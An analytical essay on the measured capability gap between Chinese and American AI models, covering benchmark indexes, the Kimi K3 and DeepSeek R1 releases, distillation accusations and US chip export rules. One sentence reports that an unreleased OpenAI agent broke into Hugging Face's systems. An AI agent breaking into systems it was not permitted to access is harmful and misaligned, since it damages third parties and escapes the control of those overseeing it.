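On Artificial Analysis' index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. scaling01 therefore put the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months, with a best guess of 1.5. Trend lines fitted to the same index gave a gap of 2.9 months.

Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 predicted one from the model's 57 points on Artificial Analysis. The two organizations' scores usually rise together, and the prediction was 158.3. A direct calculation from Epoch's early results later gave only 155.5, because Kimi K3 had done worse on Epoch's tests than its Artificial Analysis score suggested. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The lower ECI placed the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind American models, or 6.1 months by trend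 lines.

Epoch's published scores from May broadly support this. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3. OpenAI and Anthropic released these models on the same day in February, 5.3 months before Kimi K3. But scaling01's margin of error for Kimi ran from 153.9 to 158.2. The bottom of that range matches GPT-5.2 Pro, which would make the gap about 7 months, and the top matches GPT-5.5, which would make it under 3. "About five months" is a reasonable summary, but a gap of three or seven months is also consistent with the scores.

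To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7 but not released to the public. The analyst estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161. If Moonshot kept improving at the same rate, it would reach that score in December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement. At the slower rate of Chinese models as a whole, the match would come in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

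Raschka used another scale, Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which allows comparisons across several years. He found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, counting from the day its weights became public. Moonshot had promised to release the weights on July 27, eleven days after it announced the model. If it kept to that date, the gap would be 84 days counting from the announcement.

| Calculation for Kimi K3 | Months | What the choice does |
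|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 | Favors office and coding tasks |
| The same index, trend lines | 2.9 | Smooths out the latest jump |
| Progress Index, from release of the weights | 3.1 | Starts the clock later |
| Epoch's index, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 | Gives hard tests more influence |
| Epoch's index, trend lines | 6.1 | Smooths out the latest jump |
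| Forward-looking, Moonshot's trend | 8.6 | Forecasts when Moonshot matches an unreleased model |
| Forward-looking, all Chinese models | 11 | Assumes slower progress |

Most of the spread in the backward-looking figures comes from the change of tests. Moving from Artificial Analysis' index to Epoch's adds almost four months, while using trend lines adds about one. Other observers leaned towards the longer estimates. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated about eight months, looking mainly at pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

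### CAISI's eight months

The best-known official estimate is CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and published the result on May 1. It built its scale from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 had matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but CAISI found that V4 performed more like GPT-5.

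Percentage of tasks solved in CAISI's tests:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Translating software between languages (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
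| Olympiad and research science (FrontierScience) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96 | 94 | 99 |

DeepSeek V4 matches or beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and is close on two more. Most of the 199-point difference between them must therefore come from the tests in the top three rows of the table. CAISI built two of those tests itself, and it estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from only some of the tasks. Outsiders can't repeat PortBench because CAISI has not published it. Someone who distrusts CAISI has some grounds for saying that the eight-month estimate depends on three tests.

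CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, its press release quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." But the design of the 2026 evaluation removes much of the reason for suspicion. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The math contests on which DeepSeek did well are nearly useless for ranking the models, since every model scored above 90%.

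The pattern was similar in December 2025, when CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model so far. The model narrowly beat GPT-5 in one math contest but solved 40% of the tasks in a cyber benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is harder to reconcile with the four-month gap that Epoch published the same month. They differ partly because Epoch averaged over several months and compared open models with closed ones. The lull in American progress in the fall of 2025 probably also contributed, because it meant that a small difference in score could change the measured gap by months. On Epoch's index, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, almost the same as GPT-5 eight months earlier, while the slightly stronger Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. Two competent testers could easily score DeepSeek V4 differently enough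 that one would match it to GPT-5 and the other to Gemini 3 Pro.

### Estimates for cyber and other skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap only in cyber skills. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a software flaw. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as American models from four months earlier. AISI also ran models through a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the attack as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

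In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch's separate cyber index. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning, which it tested with photos of furniture assembly.

Estimates also disagree about the trend. AISI found that the cyber gap shrank during 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew from three months and 7 points in October 2025 to four months and 8 points in May 2026. The margins of error are wide enough that this increase may not be real.

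Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a general lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on how long a task AI models can complete. The calculation is a useful example of how months depend on an assumed pace. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and Mozilla estimated that the length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months:

lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

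If the length doubles every four months, as scaling01 assumes for software engineering, the same ratio gives a lag of 3.2 months. A given difference in capability amounts to a shorter lag in months when the frontier advances faster.

Many of these studies compare open models with closed ones rather than comparing countries directly. The best open models have mostly been Chinese, so the figures are a fair approximation of the gap between Chinese and American models. Raschka calculated that Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's latest model.

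### Kimi K3.1 Pro in second place

A Chinese model came closest to leading a major general index on October 23, 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Franzen listed it fourth, perhaps because the ranking can list the same model more than once, at different settings.

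Epoch's index ranked the models differently on the same day. Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra two points below Kimi, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it shared first place on Epoch's index with Opus 5.5, and that Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon tied at 166. Within three weeks, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

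By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had dropped to twelfth on Artificial Analysis' index, and its score had fallen from 55 to 47. New American releases explain the lower rank but not the lower score. A model whose weights are public does not get worse, so the index probably changed. The same seems to have happened to Kimi K3, which had 57 points in July and 44 in Franzen's October table. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on December 4, although its score of 47 is 18 points below the leading score of 65. These figures may come from different versions of the index, in which case subtracting one from another is meaningless.

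On the more stable Progress Index, Raschka scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 points and Fable 5.2 at 368 on December 3. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level on September 1, so Kimi was 93 days behind. It had been 52 days behind when Moonshot opened access to the model and 64 when it released the weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, then drops suddenly, so anyone writing a headline on the day of a Chinese release will be describing the lag near its smallest.

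The October model also casts some doubt on the July forecasts. Fable 5.1's ECI of 166 is above the 161 that scaling01 estimated for Mythos Preview. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is as able as Fable 5.1, a Chinese developer matched Mythos Preview within about six and a half months, faster than either central forecast. But it is far from certain that the two models are equally able, because Kimi K3 did noticeably better on Artificial Analysis' tests than on Epoch's.

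### What distorts the scores

Developers choose which results to publish. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and scaling01 found none on cybersecurity, biology or very long documents. Moonshot conceded in its announcement, which thezvi quotes, that Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

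Old tests cause a related problem when analysts track the gap over several years. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to apply one set of benchmarks to every generation of models, because each benchmark suits models of a particular era. Once all the leading models score close to 100%, a follower appears to have caught up because the test has no harder questions left.

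Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, so that it can recall answers it should have worked out. Testers can guard against this by keeping the questions private, as CAISI does with PortBench, but the public then has to trust the tester. Many benchmarks are also poor, whether or not they are private. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch reviewed a group of benchmarks in October and graded one as verified and three as flawed, but found too little information to judge four others.

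A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble the tests without using the test questions themselves. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open models do this more aggressively, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. In *Import AI 465*, Clark thought Kimi K3 was brittle in the way that models tuned to benchmarks are, though he is a co-founder of Anthropic and so not neutral.

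Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of this problem. It is Kimi K3 with much more of the later stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes practice across hundreds of areas. By Franzen's figures, the model's score on a test of command-line work rose from 13% to 67%, while its score on the physics test rose only from 23% to 25%. On a scientific version of the command-line test, it scored 38%, against 68% for GPT-6 Astra. This training isn't cheating, and it will benefit customers who need command-line work. But an index with many tests of that kind will overstate how much the model has improved in general.

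Models do better when they can generate more text while working on a problem, but this takes more time and money. Moonshot ran all its own tests of Kimi K3 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rated the model second to Fable 5 on a private test of office work, but it averaged almost an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Across the whole Intelligence Index, it cost $0.94 per task, against $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Testers who fix a budget in advance, as CAISI and AISI do, will rank models differently from those who let each model run without a limit.

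Weak elicitation means testers fail to bring out what a model can do, perhaps because they use unsuitable software or instructions. This usually puts the Chinese models at a disadvantage. AISI made no special effort to optimize the open models it tested and believes it slightly underestimated them. CAISI notes that its scores on the software-repair benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, software and budgets. Some measurement errors make China look closer than it is and others make it look further behind, and nobody knows how much they cancel out.

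### Whether a first place could prove a lead

Kimi K3 came first on Arena's front-end ranking while broader indexes still had American models ahead. With enough rankings, a country that trails overall is likely to top at least one. Suppose there are 20 independent leaderboards and the trailing country has a 10% chance of topping each. Its chance of topping at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This is almost as high as the chance for a leading country, so a single first place is weak evidence of an overall lead.

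First place on a broad index would be better evidence, and it would meet some of the conditions Sputnik met. Anyone can understand a ranking. If the developer releases the weights, American testers can run the model and would soon expose an invented score. But a score inflated by training for the test is much harder to expose, and the dispute over distillation would leave doubt about whether the model was China's own work. Most general indexes also have no obvious connection to military power.

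The size of the lead would matter too. Epoch's ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap, although the models' scores are more than six points apart. A Chinese lead of one or two points would be easy to dispute, and the next American release might erase it within weeks. A lead would be hard to dismiss if it appeared on several indexes, held up on private questions and lasted through a round or two of American releases, but by then it would no longer be a sudden shock.

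Who runs the tests could make up for some of this. Moonshot has strong reasons to announce a Chinese lead, while CAISI's parent department has strong reasons to avoid announcing one. If CAISI reported that a Chinese model had beaten the best American ones on private tests it had chosen in advance, very few people in Washington could dismiss the result as Chinese boasting.

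## What happened when DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 were released

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were both behind the best American models when they came out, yet each persuaded some prominent Americans that China had caught up. In January 2025, R1 set off the largest one-day loss in market value that any American company had suffered. In July 2026, the day after K3 appeared, the news site Axios declared that America's commanding lead was gone. The White House accused Moonshot of theft within a week of the release. After each release, the US government changed some of its rules but did not create a new agency.

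### DeepSeek R1 and the Sputnik comparison

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with weights that anyone could download. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek had built it for a small fraction of what OpenAI was spending. Three other Chinese developers announced rivals to OpenAI's o1 at around the same time, according to *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* by Yasir Atalan, a data fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Atalan thought the Chinese government had probably coordinated the releases but gave no evidence.

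The stock market took a week to react to R1. On January 24 the entrepreneur Neal Khosla posted that DeepSeek was a Chinese state operation, faking its low costs to make American AI unprofitable. On Sunday, January 26, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". By Monday morning DeepSeek's free app had reached the top of the App Store charts, and traders expected the chipmaker Nvidia to lose about $350 billion in market value at the opening, as Hetzner reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (2025). Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) put the loss at more than $500 billion by midday. Nvidia closed down 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion and the largest in one day for an American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.

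Some commentators went further than Andreessen. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, Zakaria thought the episode was in some ways bigger than the original. He argued that few people in 1957 believed the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one, whereas DeepSeek, a private company, had done impressive work cheaply in the most important technology of the future. He added that it was unclear how much R1 had really cost, how far DeepSeek had relied on American models and whether the Chinese government had secretly helped.

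Atalan rejected the comparison with Sputnik because DeepSeek still depended on American chips, while Sputnik owed little to American technology, and because the AI race is a long series of steps that no single feat can settle. The second reason is weaker, since Sputnik did not settle the space race either. An American satellite followed within four months, and the public was alarmed all the same. Roberts and Malik also rejected the comparison, but Atalan warned that the next Chinese breakthrough might justify it.

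R1 also surprised officials who had been hearing that the American lead was safe. According to The Washington Times (2025), Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. That estimate was roughly right, although the newspaper presented R1 as a challenge to it. By Raschka's count, R1 was 130 days behind, a little over four months. Even so, the estimate did little to prepare people for a cheap Chinese model that could do most of what o1 could.

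### The American response in 2025

Several policies that look like responses to R1 were under way before Nvidia's shares fell. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration had unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion AI program, the week R1 was released. Trump had also ordered an AI plan on January 23, 2025, before the shares fell, although The Washington Times described the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as the administration's response to Chinese progress. R1 may still have given these efforts more urgency.

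The United States loosened its chip export policy. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and set license requirements for advanced chips by tier. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies as background to that decision. Atalan had also wanted the government to reconsider the rule, partly because R1 suggested to him that Chinese engineers respond to blanket restrictions by finding their own ways around them. So one lesson Americans drew from this supposed Sputnik moment was to restrict exports more selectively.

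CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, released that September with a dismissive statement from Lutnick, was a rebuttal of the alarm rather than a reorganization in response to it.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that America's lead was gone

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Thursday, July 16, 2026, and this time alarm followed within hours. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported awe among developers and alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. It also cautioned that early tests might overstate K3's reliability, and that nobody outside Moonshot could run the model independently until the company released the weights.

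A second Axios story, *China just erased America's AI lead*, opened by saying that America's commanding lead was gone. Its evidence was that K3 came first in Arena's front-end coding ranking, placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's wider text ranking, and cost 40% less than Opus. This was good evidence that K3 was close to the best American models at some tasks, but it did not show that the American lead had disappeared. Axios conceded that American companies were already working on newer systems that could restore some of the lead.

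On July 22, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The article appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, whose owner, Alibaba, had also just released a strong model. Of scaling01's estimates for K3, only the shortest, about six weeks, fits that description. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

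The release of K3 suited the Chinese government's message. Moonshot was showing the model at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai by July 17, and within days President Xi Jinping called for "openness" in AI development. K3 was a good advertisement for openness because it was powerful and foreigners could soon download it, whether or not officials had any say in the timing of the release.

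K3 was less of a bargain than R1 had been. It cost 40% less than Opus, a much smaller gap than the one the technology specialist Alvin Graylin described to the German broadcaster DW. He said most customers would see no point in paying 10 to 20 times more for slightly better American models (*US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground*, 2026). Some versions of the leading American models cost less than K3, as Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

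Many people compared Kimi K3 with DeepSeek instead of Sputnik. A JPMorgan analyst, for example, wrote of fears of a "DeepSeek 2.0" moment. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) did use the Sputnik comparison, but applied it to open models and argued against a crackdown on them.

### Share prices as a measure of alarm

K3's effect on the market is much harder to isolate than R1's. The Nasdaq fell 1.5% on the day of the release, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) attributed the day's losses to a delay to Google's next model and slow retail sales. On Friday, indexes fell more than 6% in South Korea and Taiwan and 4% in Japan, and ChinaTechNews' *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) attributed these falls to K3. The Nasdaq lost another 1.4% that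 day. Nvidia lost 2.2%, about an eighth of its fall on the worst day of the DeepSeek panic, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026).

The main index of chip stocks was already more than 18% below its recent peak before trading opened on Friday, 卜 reported in *Kimi K3再掀“DeepSeek时刻”* ("Kimi K3 Sets Off Another 'DeepSeek Moment'"). The chipmaker TSMC had just announced larger spending plans than investors expected, and conflict in the Middle East was pushing up oil prices. Rich Privorotsky, a partner at Goldman Sachs, called the sell-off a "deleveraging event", in which investors sell because they need to reduce their borrowing.

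The chip index fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, and its companies lost $2.2 trillion in value, according to Vlastelica (2026), in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*. That is almost four times Nvidia's loss in January 2025, but K3 can explain only part of it. The index ended July 23% below its June record after rising 8.3% in two days, so it must have been about 29% below the record before that rally. It therefore fell a good deal further after K3's release, though more than half of the decline had come earlier. Vlastelica mentions cheap open models as one of several worries, the main one being whether technology companies could keep spending so much on AI.

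Share prices are a poor guide to which country leads in AI. Nvidia's shares fell in 2025 because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, and a cheap model from France could have caused the same fear. Atalan argued at the time that cheaper training would increase demand for chips by letting more people train models. Nvidia's shares rose over July 2026, although K3 was much closer to the top of the rankings than most Chinese models before it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, investors thought K3 was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic and good for everyone else.

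### The accusation against Moonshot

Six days after the release, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale. He also said the company had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called the distillation a heist, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "IP theft" and warned of sanctions.

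*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to develop K3. At the end of July, McGuire offered as evidence that K3 often told users it was Anthropic's Claude and that its writing resembled Fable's. These are reasons for suspicion, but a model could pick up both habits from the large amount of Claude-written text on the web, without its developer ever querying an Anthropic model. Anthropic's records of who used its models, and how, would be better evidence. The company had earlier accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of collecting millions of exchanges with its models.

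The best-known reply came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, rather than the company. Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days was "Guinness World Record stuff", according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Other accounts date Fable 5 to June, and scaling01 counted 37 days between the two releases. Either period is far too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. But Moonshot might have had time to add some of Fable's answers late in training, and it could have distilled older Claude models well before that. The short gap is therefore a good argument against the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, but a weaker one against the claim that Moonshot used Claude's outputs at all.

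Outside experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless", and some wrote on X that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Copyright bears on whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened. American companies forbid distillation in their terms of service, so Moonshot could have broken a contract without stealing anything. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, told DW that much of K3's success came from Moonshot's talent, infrastructure and resources. She also compared distillation to teaching students to pass tests, which gives good scores but not necessarily much understanding.

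There was even less evidence for the accusation about the chips. ChinaTechNews noted in late July that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed it, and Kratsios said only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips in Thailand for training. The Chinese government dismissed the distillation charges as baseless and called the American threats "technological bullying".

### How copying became a case for enforcement

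Nobody in this dispute said that K3 was a bad model. Moonshot's alleged copying would have mattered little if K3 had performed poorly. Officials could accept the test results and still reject what Axios had concluded from them.

Privorotsky and McGuire explained the same model in ways that imply different American responses. Privorotsky was struck that a Chinese company with less computing power than its Western rivals had narrowed the gap through better designs, artificial training data and more training after the first stage. He concluded that scaling still worked but was no longer the only way to win. If he is right, American companies need to improve their own methods. McGuire saw the model as evidence that China was using every available means to stay six to eight months behind and was becoming more dependent on American technology. The United States should then block those means and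 can otherwise keep its current approach, if McGuire is right.

McGuire would cut Chinese developers off from American chips. He doubts that the government can stop distillation completely, but he thinks it replaces only part of the training process, so the developers still need large amounts of computing power for the rest of training and to serve their models to customers. He also argues on commercial grounds that American companies won't be able to justify spending billions on frontier models if competitors can copy the results for almost nothing, which would make copying a serious problem even if the copier never takes the lead.

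German scientists made a similar argument in 1957 when they credited Soviet missiles to a captured German plan. A developer that is behind would find it hard to refute this argument by building better models, because each improvement can look like more copying. But if a Chinese model did something important first, officials would struggle to blame distillation, though they could still complain about the chips.

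### What each camp wanted

The day after K3's release, David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, blamed American regulation. He wrote that the country was tying itself in knots with bans on new data centers and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he added. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* described the post as a response to that proposal and noted that Sacks had recommended light regulation for years.

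Others drew different lessons just as quickly. By July 17 the investor Vinod Khosla had blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wanted Congress to investigate and questioned why American companies were spending a trillion dollars when Chinese companies spent so much less. Sputnik also set off arguments about what had gone wrong, but the government agreed that it needed a civilian space program. After K3, some of the proposed remedies conflicted. Sacks wanted fewer controls on American developers, while those who wanted to stop Chinese copying needed those developers to watch their customers more closely.

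The sharpest dispute was over Chinese open-weight models. Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Bessent's sanctions would have made them risky to use. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had never asked for a ban. According to McGuire, the discussions in Washington were about Chinese models, and nobody was trying to ban open-weight models in general. He thought the risk would grow as the models improved, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

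ChinaTechNews argued that a ban would handicap American researchers while everyone else kept using the models. It cited Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself after an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also thought the United States should embrace Chinese AI. Nvidia had an interest in this, since K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and, as McGuire noted, almost all the cloud chips that can run it come from American companies.

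### The November rule on remote access to chips

American controls had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centers in other countries. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) described the aim as preventing Chinese and other restricted companies from using data centers abroad to get around existing controls. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the text of the rule stated more directly that the restrictions would make it harder for such companies to train advanced models.

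The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them:

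12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

A frontier developer uses far more than that. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts data centers that share work over a network as one, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its work among linked sites. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a license.

A second part of the rule requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. It exempts companies based in the United States if the exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had not enforced for 18 months.

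Both parts closely fit the accusation against Moonshot, including the mention of Thailand. Kratsios had said that Moonshot's use of the chips broke export rules, but the government needed a new rule to require licenses for this kind of access. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". If the old rules did not clearly forbid renting chips in Thailand, Moonshot may have used a loophole, although Kratsios also accused it of acquiring the servers themselves.

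K3 probably added to the pressure for the rule, but a similar rule might well have come without it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. BIS issued the rule days after Huang resigned from Nvidia over ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of passing on Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions that Congress would scrutinize the administration's record on smuggling, and describes a trend towards tighter controls since October 2022.

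### New rules without new institutions

The remote-access rule took effect 126 days after K3's release, on November 19, 2026. The US government also created ARPA 126 days after Sputnik's launch, but that was a very different response because ARPA was a new organization, and it still exists. The 2026 rule amended existing export regulations, and a later administration could drop it as easily as the current administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

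Existing bodies also did most of the other work. CAISI and Britain's AISI tested K3's cyber skills together, and the NSA, CISA and FBI published the September accusation against six Chinese developers. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the chip rule and directed BIS to issue it. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This suggests that control over chip policy was moving within the government, but nobody created anything comparable to NASA.

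What the government said about who was ahead hardly changed either. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it called the United States the global leader in advanced computing and "super intelligence". An administration that still believed this had good reason to protect its lead but little reason to reorganize as if it had lost it.

### Which conditions of 1957 the releases met

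Neither release met all six of the conditions that made Sputnik so hard to dismiss.

| Condition | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptible to laypeople | Yes, through a free app and the fall in Nvidia's shares | Partly, but mostly to developers and investors |
| Checkable by the target with its own means | Yes for its ability, no for its cost | Yes, especially after Moonshot released the weights on July 27 |
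| Hard to fake | Yes for its ability, no for its cost | Mostly, though some tests may have flattered it |
| Plainly the rival's own work | No, because of the American chips | No, because of the chips and the distillation charge |
| Contrary to expectation | Yes | Yes, but less so after DeepSeek |
| Tied to military power | Weakly | Weakly, mainly through cyber skills |

R1 did better on the first condition because millions of people could try the app themselves. But much of the shock came from its reported low cost, which outsiders couldn't check. Khosla's claim that DeepSeek had faked the figure was therefore hard to refute, whereas anyone could have refuted a similar claim about the model's ability by running the model.

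K3 surprised many people in Washington, where officials had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. But investors and officials had by then been through one panic over a Chinese model and had seen American companies stay ahead. This may partly explain why Nvidia's shares fell much less than after R1.

Both releases fell short of a Sputnik-style shock most clearly because people could doubt that the achievement was China's own. The use of American chips would have been enough to raise doubts, since a country that depends on its rival's hardware has not obviously passed it. A second doubt was whether the models had been distilled from American ones. Zakaria had already raised this about R1, and distillation became the official American account of K3.

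Open weights also made it easier for the United States to reassure itself. Outside checks had confirmed the Soviet announcement in 1957, but when American and British testers checked K3 in 2026, they concluded that it was probably about six months behind American models in cyber skills.

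## Results that anyone can check

American officials could accept that Kimi K3 was a strong model and still argue about what its test scores meant. A proof, the factors of a large number or a win over a world champion is harder to dispute, because outsiders can check it without trusting the developer. In the autumn of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced several such results in mathematics. No comparable first result from a Chinese laboratory has become widely known. China itself had a shock of this kind in 2016 and 2017, when Google's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players.

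### Why checking is easier than finding

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Someone who divides it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, needs 24 attempts to find that 89 goes into it exactly. Someone who already has the factors needs one multiplication to confirm them:

89 × 97 = 8,633

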